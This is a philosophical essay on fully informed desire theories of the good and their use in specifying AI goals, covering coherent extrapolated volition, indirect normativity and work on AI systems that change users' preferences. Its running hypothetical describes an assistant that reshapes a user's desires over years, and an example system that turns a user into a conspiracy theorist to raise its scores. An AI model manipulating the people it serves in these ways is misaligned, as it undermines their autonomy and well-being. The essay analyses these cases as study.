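The comparison with chess explains why vague praise of wisdom won't do as a goal. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while people disagree about which changes improve a person's judgement, so an exact procedure could still compute the wrong thing. Yudkowsky hopes to reduce this risk by letting people's informed wishes determine how the AI extrapolates them. The programmers would still have to choose the first version of the procedure, and he accepts that different first versions might lead to different final procedures.

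Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats extrapolation as more than a method. It defines what someone means by "right" as whatever the extrapolation of her present mind would endorse, so the objections to definitions apply to it. The AI proposal does not depend on this theory, since someone could reject it and still think that extrapolation is a good way to discover what people value. In 2004 Yudkowsky denied that a machine running his proposal would have any moral authority, and he said he would have no duty to change his opinions to match its conclusions.

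The theory also covers manipulation. If a pill would make someone approve of murder, taking it would not make murder right, because "right" still refers to the extrapolation of the mind that person had before taking it. Ana could use the same reasoning to object in advance to an assistant that planned to retrain her. But the theory defines what is right by a person's mind at a particular moment, and Ana has now had the assistant for five years. When she says "right" today, she is referring to the extrapolation of a mind that the assistant helped to form.

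### Indirect normativity and Christiano's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *indirect normativity* for a wider family of proposals that includes Yudkowsky's. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by referring to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, and points readers to chapter 13 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A programmer using this approach might tell the AI to pursue whatever people would list as good after reflection, instead of writing the list themselves, which would be direct specification. Nobody then needs to complete the list beforehand, and it may still include things the programmers forgot.

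Paul Christiano (2012), an AI alignment researcher, tried to make such a goal precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He starts with a model of one person, fitted to her observed behaviour. He imagines this simulated person in a protected setting with very powerful computers, where she can think about what would be good. The AI's goal is to satisfy whatever values she eventually settles on. In principle, a program could calculate how good any outcome is by her standards, but it would take so long to run that the AI would have to reason about its output instead.

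Yudkowsky specifies in advance how extrapolation should change people, such as by giving them better beliefs and more self-knowledge. Christiano leaves more of this to the simulated person, who can decide what to study and which arguments to trust. This makes the goal easier to state, but the result depends heavily on one person and her surroundings. She also resembles the lone thinker in a padded cell whom Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, although she could presumably use her computer to learn what other people think.

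While deliberating, she would also have to decide how much everyone else's wishes count. If she is generous, the AI may serve billions of people, but the goal doesn't require her to be. Yudkowsky's goal includes everyone from the start, which makes it fairer but much harder to specify.

Christiano did not think his version was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he did not recommend running an AI with these values. To his knowledge, though, it was the first exactly specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He also saw a practical advantage in leaving philosophical questions to someone with time to think, while people in the real world concentrated on avoiding catastrophe. He later admitted that an AI might become able to gain power before it could reason well about such an abstract goal.

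### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky and Arbital both start with everyone alive at the time and give each person equal weight. Animals, the dead and possible minds on other planets get no direct say. If animals matter, Arbital argues, well-informed people will want to protect them, and the AI will act on that wish. Giving animals a direct say would settle whether they matter before anyone had reflected on it. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be ones that people would regret having included.

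Arbital notes that a similar argument would justify extrapolating only the wishes of the people who build the AI, because if it is right to care about everyone else, the builders' informed wishes will presumably include them. It answers on grounds of fairness and politics. Living people can object to being left out and may fight over control of the AI, and "everyone alive" is a simple group that rivals could agree on before they know the result. But babies and tribes who have never heard of AI can't object either, and Arbital includes them partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. Many animals will live in it too, so this reason doesn't justify including babies but not animals.

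A commenter on the Arbital page challenges giving everyone equal weight. Others could argue for including everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people in proportion to their present influence. If the aim is to prevent a fight, the obvious course is to give each person enough influence that nobody gains by breaking the agreement. Equal weights may not prevent a fight, because they would take influence away from almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter seems to be right that fairness and peace are different aims, since equal weights are easier to defend as fair than as something the powerful would accept.

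Another alternative would extrapolate each person separately and give each her own wish. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because the programmers would have to set permanent rules for how individuals affect each other. A collective process could later decide to leave everything to individuals, but he sees no way to move from an individual process to a collective one. He also worries that an AI serving only a baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into something very strange, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult. Most adults would want the baby to grow up, but an individual process would give their wishes no weight.

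### Harmful wishes

People can agree on something bad. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point to sociopaths and sadists as a reason to doubt that AI systems should follow human preferences at all. Sadists are a small minority, but ordinary selfishness could also cause harm on an enormous scale. Yudkowsky describes a scenario, which he calls "a real possibility", in which 80% of people, even after extrapolation, care only about themselves. They might agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it.

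His first reply is that the standard people use to condemn such an outcome must also come from human minds. Extrapolation can take into account the judgement of someone who recoils from the torture. This is a good answer to the claim that humanity has no decent values to extrapolate, but it does not help if only 20% of people recoil, because their horror might not outweigh everyone else's indifference.

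Yudkowsky refuses to write a list of rights that the AI may never violate into the starting procedure, because he thinks the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on the world. He guesses that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He would consider letting a "Last Judge" look at the planned outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also refuse to start the system, but they could not adjust the result to suit themselves.

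Even a yes-or-no check could stop a system that was working correctly. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build the system and discover that the future it plans contains no glorious deaths in battle. They might stop it for that reason alone. But if they refused to look, they might miss a fault that would turn everyone into paperclips. A judge needs to tell moral progress from a malfunction, and both may look horrifying at first.

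Arbital proposes a more elaborate check. The AI first extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth. It then extrapolates the wishes of only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, to see whether they would accept the result. If they wouldn't, the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes again, leaving out the parts of anyone's decision-making that would ignore other people if given unchecked power. If the contributors' informed selves vote against this second result too, the AI shuts down. Arbital argues that a selfish person can hardly complain about losing influence this way, because he thinks it acceptable to ignore others when he can.

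This check seems better than letting the contributors write the plan, since they can only block it. But it is no use if their informed selves are as selfish as everyone else's. It also gives a few people a power that the proposal was supposed to deny them, and others may not trust them to use it only against atrocities.

A small cruel minority can be dangerous too, depending on how the AI combines people's wishes. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in one version of Bostrom's parliament. In that version, people bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, a lottery will make one of them dictator. Suppose 99% of people would use this power to create a heaven worth 1 to everyone, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone but themselves. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly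 worse than nothing. The cruel 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell, and everyone else would do better to accept.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start with such a lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

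Arbital advises against making coherent extrapolated volition the goal of the first very capable AI, because terms such as "know more" are hard to define without relying on values and the system would act on its own over an unlimited range of problems. It recommends that the first such system carry out a limited task that reduces the immediate danger, and treats extrapolation as something people could agree to attempt afterwards. Yudkowsky's 2023 note is more pessimistic, saying that people of present human intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement the proposal even with a long time to think about it.

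## Whether a fully informed self has authority over the actual one

Suppose someone built Yudkowsky's machine, asked it only about Ana, and correctly learned that Ana-Plus wants Ana to give up the quiz and go back to her old friends. Ana says she doesn't care. She accepts that a better-informed version of her would want this, but she can't see why that woman's wishes should count for more than her own.

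The best-known argument on Ana's side comes from Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She begins with the appeal of what she calls a "birds-eye point of view", which takes in all of a person's possible lives. Someone choosing between a quiet job and a risky one often thinks she could choose well if she knew what each life would be like to live, so this point of view would seem to settle the matter. Rosati doubts that it would, partly because no coherent self may be able to occupy it, and partly because the actual person may not care what such a self wants for her, which is Ana's concern.

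### Rosati's argument

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about, or would care about in ordinary good conditions.
2. So if her good is whatever her fully informed self would want for her, the fact that this self wants something must matter to her in those conditions.
3. To appreciate what every possible life would be like, the informed self may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks, and these may change what the informed self cares about.
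4. A person without those capacities may not care what such a self wants for her, even in ordinary good conditions.
5. Therefore, what her fully informed self wants for her may not be good for her.

Norlin explains that by ordinary good conditions Rosati means that the person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. A man in a deep depression may care about nothing, but treatment can still be good for him, because he would care about getting better if he were not depressed. The requirement is also mild because Ana need not already want her friends' company. According to Shemmer, Rosati requires only that the news that she would want it under full information has some "pull" for her.

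Norlin illustrates the problem with the example of a man, Victor, who freely points out his friends' faults. To understand how these remarks affect people, Victor's informed self, Victor-Plus, has to feel with them, so he has an empathy that Victor lacks. Victor-Plus wants Victor to keep these remarks to himself, and Victor answers that a man so tender-hearted would naturally say that. The review compares Victor to a person who hates chocolate and doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

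The pie is a poor example against Railton, since his ideal advisor would know that the actual woman hates chocolate and would want her to order something else. Victor is a harder case because the advice comes from a concern he doesn't have, and an advisor who adjusted for this might have no advice left to give.

Victor-Plus may want Victor to be tactful for his friends' sake. From that we would learn something about kindness but little about what is good for Victor. Sobel notes that defenders of informed desire have traditionally allowed that only some of a person's informed desires concern her own good, which leaves room for knowing self-sacrifice, but have found it difficult to say which ones do. For the example to work, then, Victor-Plus has to think that Victor himself would live better with closer friendships. Victor could still understand part of that advice. If he likes having people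 to dine with, somebody can point out that two of them have stopped inviting him. But he can't grasp that a kind of closeness he has never felt would be worth having for itself.

One way to resist the argument is to reject its starting point. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, concludes that none of Rosati's five arguments for internalism succeeds. He also attacks the version she prefers, "two-tier internalism", on which something is good for a person only if they would care about it under suitable conditions and would also, in ordinary good conditions, care about that fact. In his view, this conflicts with every substantive theory of well-being. Such a conflict could arise over a man who enjoys his garden every morning but has no interest in how any idealized version of himself would react to it. If things could be good for him only when he had such an interest, his mornings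 in the garden would do him no good, which is absurd.

Rosati's premise may therefore be too strong, but Railton can't easily use this in his own defence, because he accepts a form of internalism himself. In a passage quoted by Sarch, he says that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Sobel reports Enoch's objection that Railton wanted a connection with the person as she actually is, not with her ideal advisor. If being "rational and aware" requires unlimited knowledge and imagination, what is supposed to be valuable for a person may attract only her ideal advisor and not her.

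Sobel answers that Railton wanted to avoid an "intolerably alienating" account of a person's good and never claimed that people must already want whatever is good for them. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly required only that a reason be capable of motivating someone. If a reason had to succeed in motivating people, nobody could fail to act on a good one, but people often do. On Sobel's view, the connection with the actual person holds as long as an accurate picture of the option would engage her own desires.

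That is enough for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and would want clear liquids if he knew what they would do. It may not be enough for Victor. If an accurate picture of close friendship doesn't appeal to him until he acquires an empathy he now lacks, then its appeal comes from the new empathy.

### When people have reason to listen

Rosati is unsure how far her argument goes. In passages that Shemmer quotes, she doesn't insist that the informed self be the same person as the actual one in the ordinary sense. People can accept its authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made them look for a bird's-eye view. A woman who wonders whether she should have had children is already asking what the other life would have been like, so an answer from someone who knew would matter to her.

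This is a sensible concession, but it doesn't help Ana much because she isn't wondering about anything. Her assistant could keep her from wondering by filling any evening when she might start.

The concession also assumes that the informed self is still answering the question the person asked. Shemmer reports Rosati's further worry that becoming fully informed would change someone's personality so much that it might introduce repugnant traits. Shemmer adds his own example, in which a man's informed self converts to a religion. His information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. The convert wants his actual self to convert too, but Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual man to adopt a faith because someone rather like him had adopted it.

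Murphy compares Rosati's complaint with Ronald Dworkin's older one against John Rawls. Rawls based principles of justice on what people would agree to in an imaginary choice, and Dworkin questioned whether such an agreement binds actual people. The comparison fits only in part. Contracts bind because people consent to them, and nobody has consented to an imaginary contract. Advice, though, is useful because of what the adviser knows, and people often take account of reactions they only imagine, as when a man deletes an angry email because he would regret sending it in the morning. But he already cares about tomorrow's regret, while Victor has no such interest in Victor-Plus.

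### Keeping the advisor close to the person

Several writers have tried to restore the informed self's authority by limiting how far it may differ from the actual person. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends a version of this approach to reasons for action. Her main example, which Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson, is a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. A rational advisor therefore wants her to leave the court and calm down.

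So Tubert's advisor treats the person's abilities and *unmotivated* desires as fixed. Unmotivated desires are those the person hasn't reasoned her way to from other desires. Someone may want to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach. If the bus doesn't go there, the advisor can ignore her desire for the bus, but not her desire for the beach. Every piece of advice thus starts from something the person wants and recommends something she can do. Tubert argues, against Smith and Philip Pettit, that this leaves no room for reasons unconnected to the agent's own psychology.

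Victor could follow such an advisor. Victor-Plus would stop asking him to feel what his friends feel and might suggest that he give his opinion only when people ask for it, which would keep them inviting him to dinner.

The method has a serious drawback in Ana's case. Her desire for the nightly quiz no longer rests on any other desire, so the advisor has to leave it alone. She no longer wants to see her old friends, so the advisor can't appeal to that wish, although some other desire, such as a liking for good conversation, might lead back to them. Ana would accept most of what this advisor told her, but only because the advisor would seldom disagree with her assistant.

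Norlin proposes limiting what the informed self knows to everything the person is *capable* of knowing, and suggests that Rosati might accept the resulting account. He compares theories of the good with the standard account of colour, on which something is yellow if it looks yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. A theory of the good must also specify the kind of person and the conditions. Norlin thinks the choice between full and limited information is mostly a matter of detail once a philosopher has decided whether what is good varies from person to person.

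The detail makes a large difference to Victor, because a self that knew only what he is capable of knowing might have no more empathy than he does, and so would never give the unwelcome advice. But it is hard to say what he is capable of knowing. In an afternoon he might learn that his remarks annoy people. After a year of practice he might learn to see it in their faces, and after ten he might feel it. Ana's case has a different problem. If the assistant has weakened her ability to imagine an evening without it, she can now know less, so her limited advisor knows less too, and the test would become more lenient as the damage got worse.

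Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts without weakening them. Rosati claims that such accounts identify a person with her current motivational system, and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. People may hold personal ideals that conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu replies that these ideals are themselves part of the motivational system. If Victor would like to be a kinder man, the advice of an empathetic self can appeal to that wish, even though he feels no sympathy yet.

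This is probably the best reply to Rosati, because many people do hold ideals that their feelings don't match. Someone can be bored by opera and still wish she loved it. But the reply works only for people who have a suitable ideal. Victor may be proud of his bluntness, in which case Victor-Plus conflicts with his ideals as well as his feelings.

Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information would make to a person's motives are beneficial, but it is not obvious what standard of benefit he can use. If the standard is the informed self's approval, Victor can object that he never accepted that self as a judge. If the standard is Victor's own, some of the changes will fail to meet it. Beaulieu might instead mean that the changes make someone a better judge, much as better hearing makes someone a better judge of pianos. A man who can't hear the difference between pianos might still take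 a friend with good ears when he buys one, because he wants a piano that sounds good, perhaps to his daughter. If he had no interest in how pianos sound, his friend's better hearing would carry no weight with him.

### When the informed self is very different

Victor-Plus is recognizably human, but Carlsmith doubts that a fully informed being would be, since it would need far more memory and mental capacity than any human has. He imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy.

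Galaxy Joe presents his ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something the original Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness and mentions abstract jazz, but when asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. The original Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be an enormous mistake.

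Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone badly wrong. He would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same changes, but this proves little, because brainwashing would also produce agreement.

Railton has a partial defence when the question is what would be good for one person. An advisor as powerful as galaxy Joe would know that the original Joe gets nothing from the patterns of light and a great deal from puppies, so he could hardly recommend the light for Joe's own sake. The defence is much weaker when someone is choosing a whole future, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, because the choice affects who will exist and what they will be like. There may then be no settled tastes for the advisor to respect. Yudkowsky's idea of distance helps by giving less weight to wishes that nobody today could understand. But this restricts the informed self's authority,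 and if galaxy Joe is right about the patterns of light, something of great value is lost.

The worry that an idealized self might think its ordinary counterpart better off dead goes back to a 1994 article by Sobel. Such a self, used to immense mental powers, might see an ordinary life much as healthy people see life after a severe brain injury.

Much of that reaction would come from contrast. A concert pianist who injures her hand may find it unbearable to play badly, while her neighbour has always played that badly and enjoys it every evening. The pianist's misery shows how bad it is to lose a skill, but it gives the neighbour no reason to stop playing. So Ana-Plus should imagine living as Ana without remembering having been Ana-Plus, which is close to one of Harman's repairs to Railton's test. Sobel's later work gives a reason for this. To count, the informed self's attitude should respond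 to what Ana's life is actually like, and that life doesn't include losing superhuman abilities.

The answer reduces the worry but does not remove it. In a 1994 article that Murphy quotes, Sobel says the limitations that idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. If Ana ever got through a cello suite, much of her pleasure would come from how hard it had been for her. An advisor who can play anything at sight would have to appreciate that pleasure without finding the suite hard.

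The definition doesn't require the informed self to be kind, either. Shemmer imagines one who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. Few people would infer that hard work is good for the actual self, and most would suspect the informed self of wanting to see him suffer. We could instruct the informed self to want for the actual self whatever he wants for himself, except things the actual self wouldn't enjoy, such as wine too subtle for his palate. Shemmer objects that this instruction uses the notion of pleasure, which he thinks a desire theory has to explain. The instruction would still work for someone who only wants evidence about a person's good, because she can rely on ordinary ideas of pleasure and kindness.

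### Why anyone should idealize

Rosati asks why Ana should listen to Ana-Plus, while Enoch asks why anyone who bases value on desires should introduce Ana-Plus at all. He compares correcting desires to repairing a watch, which is worth doing only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. His comparison is part of a larger dilemma that Sobel sets out. If desires make things good for people, there is a natural reason to rely on their actual desires, because these connect a person with her good. But people often want things that are bad for them, as with the glass of bleach. Informed desires are a better guide, but Enoch thinks that a theorist who switches to them no longer has that reason for relying on desires.

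Enoch also considers the defence that informed desires simply give the right answers. He replies that a philosopher could construct many theories that do so, and that a good theory needs something more in its favour. David Lewis instead appealed to ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether something is good often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they are discovering a value that is already there. But he concedes that his objection doesn't apply to theorists who propose to *revise* how people think about value. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so the objection applies to fewer theories than it seems to.

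Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get answers they already wanted, since anyone rigging a theory would be unlikely to appeal to a self whose opinions are so hard to discover. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because the same difficulty makes it easy to attribute one's own opinions to that self.

His main reply, which he illustrates with ice cream, is that information shows people what an option is really like. A theory therefore needs only enough idealization to serve that purpose. Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that their imagination be perfectly accurate. Sobel presumes that they stopped there because someone can have a completely accurate sense of an option without knowing every truth. Ana-Plus doesn't need to know the mass of Jupiter to know what an evening with the old friends would be like, so she can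 be much less strange than galaxy Joe.

She does need to know how the evening would feel, which raises Rosati's problem. Victor-Plus can't have an accurate sense of close friendship unless he can feel it. Sobel's best answer to Enoch therefore supports the third step of Rosati's argument, that an informed self may need capacities the actual person lacks.

Hubin avoids the difficulty by giving authority only to the intrinsic desires that people actually have. As Sobel describes this view, someone who is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted has discovered that she never intrinsically desired it. Many of the cases that make informed desires attractive fit Hubin's view. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) says that he would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. He would also be less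 keen to give up philosophy to become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Presumably he wanted justice and a decent income all along, and the information only helps him to pursue them. Carlsmith wonders whether idealization owes too much of its appeal to examples like these, in which people correct a mistake about means.

Enoch also objects to Hubin's approach, asking why some actual desires should count and others not. Sobel thinks this question shows how much Enoch is demanding. Enoch's starting point would give authority to every desire a person has, even one that rests on a mistake, such as the thirsty man's desire to drink from the glass of bleach. It is hard to see why anyone attracted to desire theories should start there. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which again criticizes philosophers who reduce moral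 or other normative facts to people's responses but rarely count all the responses people actually have.

Sobel's argument is stronger when information corrects someone's understanding of an option. Enoch's question is harder to answer when becoming informed would give someone new concerns. An accurate sense of friendship may require empathy, but it doesn't follow that an empathetic man's reactions determine what is good for Victor.

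### If informed desire only indicates value

Objectivists about well-being can easily explain why Victor-Plus might be worth listening to. They hold that some things, usually including friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. If they are right about friendship, Victor-Plus wants it for Victor because he can recognize how good it is. On this account, idealization makes sense for the same reason that better-informed witnesses are usually more reliable, but the informed wish only indicates what is good and doesn't make it good.

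Objectivism also allows a different criticism of what the assistant did to Ana. If her informed approval is only evidence of what is good for her, people can ask whether the training has made that evidence less reliable. More facts may not correct her judgment if she has lost her sense of what friendship is worth.

But the objectivist also has a problem with alienation. She may have to say that close friendship is good for Victor even if he couldn't care about it under any circumstances. Sarch's case against internalism makes this easier to accept, but Rosati's first argument against informed approval depends on internalism, so it fails if internalism is false. Nobody can consistently use that argument to reject Ana-Plus's verdict and then replace the verdict with goods that Ana might care about just as little.

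The argument doesn't support a return to actual approval either. Rosati later wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare, and those include the simple theory on which Ana scored 11.

In 1984, Derek Parfit suggested a compromise that combines the two requirements. On this view, what is good for someone is to engage in worthwhile activities *and* to strongly want to do so. Suppose that friendship and music are worthwhile and that the quiz and the dramas are not. If we reuse the invented intensities and count only the worthwhile things that Ana wants and gets, she scored 6 five years ago, for her friends, and scores 0 today. We can then say that the assistant has made her life worse without claiming that she would now benefit from company she doesn't want.

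This matches many people's reaction to Ana better than the desire theories do, but it depends on someone's judgement that quizzes are not worthwhile. A natural way to check that judgement is to ask people who know both quizzes and friendship well. That uses informed approval as evidence again, and it will be poor evidence if assistants have trained those people too.

### Which verdicts Ana could accept

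Rosati's argument affects some of Ana-Plus's wishes much more than others. Suppose Ana has been tired for months and the assistant keeps telling her that everyone is. Ana-Plus wants her to see a doctor. Ana can accept this as soon as anyone explains it, without any view about the authority of idealized selves, because she wants to be well and a blood test can show whether something is wrong.

Advice about the old friends is harder to accept. Suppose again that the visits would be awkward at first but would become the best part of Ana's week by spring. Ana doesn't miss these people and can't imagine enjoying their company. But she does want to enjoy her evenings, and trying the visits would risk only a few dull ones. If her sister, whom she has reason to trust, knows her well and also expects the visits to go well, the advice passes Shemmer's test and Ana has a reason to try them.

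By spring Ana may say she was wrong about her friends. Her agreement then can't fully justify the visits, because the assistant, given five years, could also get her to agree with almost anything. It matters more that she knew beforehand what the visits were for and could stop them whenever she liked. It also matters that her sister can't make the evenings enjoyable just to prove a point, whereas the assistant can add warm praise to whatever it recommends.

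Now suppose the training has affected Ana more deeply, so that she feels little for anyone, and recovering what she has lost would take two years of effort. Ana-Plus wants her to make the effort. A trial of a few evenings would show nothing, and Ana is in much the same position as Victor. Ana-Plus could still appeal to an ideal, as Beaulieu suggests, if Ana would like to be someone her friends can count on. Ana might then accept two unrewarding years as people accept the early years of learning an instrument.

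If Ana-Plus were more like galaxy Joe, she might want something for Ana that no human could understand. Ana would have no reason to obey her, even if Ana-Plus had often been right about simpler matters. Ana might still sensibly avoid closing off the option permanently, in case people come to understand it later.

The assistant partly controls which of these positions Ana is in. If it removes her interest in her friends but leaves her wish to be a good friend, she can still recognize a reason to go back to them. She can't if it also removes that wish and nothing else she cares about gives her such a reason. Anyone objecting on her behalf would then have to appeal to what she cared about five years ago, or argue that friendship is good for her whether she cares about it or not.

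## Whether full information gives a single answer

Every claim about what Ana-Plus wants assumes that there is one fully informed version of Ana and that she has a settled opinion, which may be false. Perhaps nobody could take in everything Ana-Plus is supposed to know and still prefer one life to another. Or perhaps there could be many equally well-informed versions of Ana, and they would give her different advice. In either case, Ana would have no single verdict to accept or reject, however good our methods for finding one.

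### An advisor with no character of her own

Rosati's second argument against full-information accounts starts from a difference between choosing an ice cream and choosing a life. As Norlin explains it, someone can try both licorice and peach ice cream and compare them, because her tastes afterward don't depend on which one she ate. Living a life, however, changes the person who lives it. Victor, who freely points out his friends' faults, could spend the next thirty years learning to notice how they feel, or he could carry on not noticing. Either way, he would develop some sensibilities and lose others.

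Victor-Plus has to know what both lives are like from the inside. To appreciate the sympathetic life, he must care how his friends feel. To appreciate the obtuse one, he must be able to insult a friend over dinner and enjoy the rest of the meal, which a sympathetic man can't do. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Only someone with a certain character can fully appreciate certain lives.
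2. Some of these characters are incompatible.
3. So an advisor who fully appreciates all of these lives can't have a fixed character.
4. People prefer one life to another because of the character they have.
5. So this advisor has no basis for preferring any of the lives.

Norlin describes such an advisor as "chameleon-like" but doubts that Rosati has proved her impossible. In his view, Rosati can only insist that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems.

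The third step does look too quick. A kind novelist can write a convincing bully and still dislike bullies afterwards. Beaulieu argues that someone with a good enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. A man who was painfully shy at twenty and is sociable at forty remembers both conditions and can say which he prefers.

But he answers as a sociable man. If he became shy again at sixty, he might remember the parties as exhausting. Similarly, a sympathetic Victor-Plus might be ashamed of the obtuse years, while an obtuse Victor-Plus with the same memories might see the sympathetic ones as thirty years of needless worry. So an advisor can probably know both lives and still prefer one, but his preference may come from the character we gave him, and the facts don't determine which character that should be.

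### Living every life in turn

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach "unworkable". As crazy88 and the co-author explain, he relies on the claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil someone's judgement of another. Suppose Ana-Plus lives as a concert cellist and then lives Ana's actual life. When she plays badly in Ana's life, she learns what that is like for a former concert cellist, not what it is like for Ana.

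The most plausible repair is to give Ana-Plus amnesia between lives. She lives one life, forgets it, and lives the next, until she has lived them all. Then she gets all her memories back and gives her advice.

Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. Ana's evenings with the quiz feel cosy partly because she has nothing else in mind. When Ana-Plus remembers them alongside the evenings of a soloist, a nun and a mother of five, they may seem dreary or wonderfully restful. Nobody living any of those lives had the outlook Ana-Plus has at that moment, and we have no particular reason to trust it over theirs.

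He also thinks the process might drive Ana insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps only a mind very unlike hers could recover all those lifetimes at once and remain calm. It would then be unclear why that mind's advice should be the standard for Ana.

The worry about sanity seems the weaker of these objections, at least against Railton, who already gives the advisor unlimited powers of thought and imagination, so a calm temperament is a small addition. The objection about memory is harder to answer. Ana-Plus could relive two lives as often as she liked and note how each felt at the time, without relying on one final look back. That would probably work for a narrow question, such as which life is more enjoyable, because she would only have to report what she found. But she couldn't judge this way how much enjoyment matters compared with friendship or playing the cello well,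 because that requires an outlook of her own.

Sobel claims that people can judge some lives only by living them. This matters less to someone who uses informed approval only as evidence, because she can set aside the comparisons that are too hard and still use the easier ones. For example, someone can know that she should avoid becoming a heroin addict without ever having been one.

Sobel's 2009 ice cream analogy doesn't show how anyone could get an accurate sense of a whole life. His tester can change the order of the flavours so that toothpaste or the previous spoonful doesn't distort the result. Someone sampling lives could prevent such distortion only through amnesia, which Sobel had criticized fifteen years earlier.

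### Which Ana to idealize

Even if we could turn any actual person into a coherent, fully informed advisor, we would still have to decide which Ana to start with, since her informed selves from different years may disagree. crazy88 and the co-author call this Sobel's "too many voices" objection, and they explain why the obvious answers don't work. Picking the Ana of one date seems arbitrary. Combining several Anas requires a way to weigh their wishes against each other. Assuming that they all agree would require an argument.

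One option is to let a person's last self judge, since she has seen how everything turned out. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change people's preferences, proposes judging a whole course of events by the preferences a person has at the end of it. If she would then prefer some change that was readily available, this counts against the system's behaviour. The motive is sensible, because people often resent an effort at the time and are glad of it later.

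But the choice that the last self is supposed to judge can affect who she is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt an example from Parfit about a man called Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but if he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. So if the assistant motivates him, he will end up wishing it hadn't, and if it leaves him alone, he will presumably end up wishing it had. More information may not help him, since he already accepts that poetry might make him unhappy.

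Carroll and colleagues define this kind of conflict exactly. Let θ be a state of mind a person could reach, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let R_θ be the scores she would give in that state to an AI system's actions. A policy, meaning a complete plan for how the system acts, is optimal with respect to θ if it gives the highest expected total of R_θ. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind she could reach.

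In their example, Bob wants an AI system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would always want to see them, even if he later stopped believing them. The first showing scores −100, because Bob still hates the theories, and each later one scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's score at each moment, three showings give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If it uses only his initial preferences, it never shows him the theories. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the same rule would keep him one.

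Most people will side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same scores can make the influence look desirable. Suppose Bob hated the idea of exercise classes but would love them once he had started. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone which Bob should count. Full information might settle the original case, because conspiracy theories are mostly false, and a Bob who knew this would presumably lose his taste for them. It seems less likely to settle what Derek should do, or whether Ana should spend her evenings on the quiz, since neither question depends on a false belief.

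### Choosing how to idealize

Full information can still give different answers after a baseline self is chosen, because there are many ways to make the same person better informed. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would convert him too. If idealizing him includes reading every book, his informed self will be an egoist who thinks the novel showed him the truth, but if it leaves out this novel, his informed self may be an altruist who thinks the novel brainwashes people.

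The test therefore needs a rule for distinguishing changes that make a person a better judge from changes that only make them different. Carlsmith considers three possible sources for this rule and finds problems with each.

The rule might be neutral, meaning that it doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But suppose Ana is torn between loyalty to her friends and a quiet life. If the facts she knows now don't settle which to want for its own sake, it is hard to see how the remaining facts could. Philosophers usually add other conditions, such as empathy, vivid imagination and a calm mood. But any reason for having Ana decide when she is calm, rather than when she is angry or in love, seems to rely on a view about what matters. Velleman made a similar objection to Brandt, that accurate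 pictures of the same facts can affect people differently.

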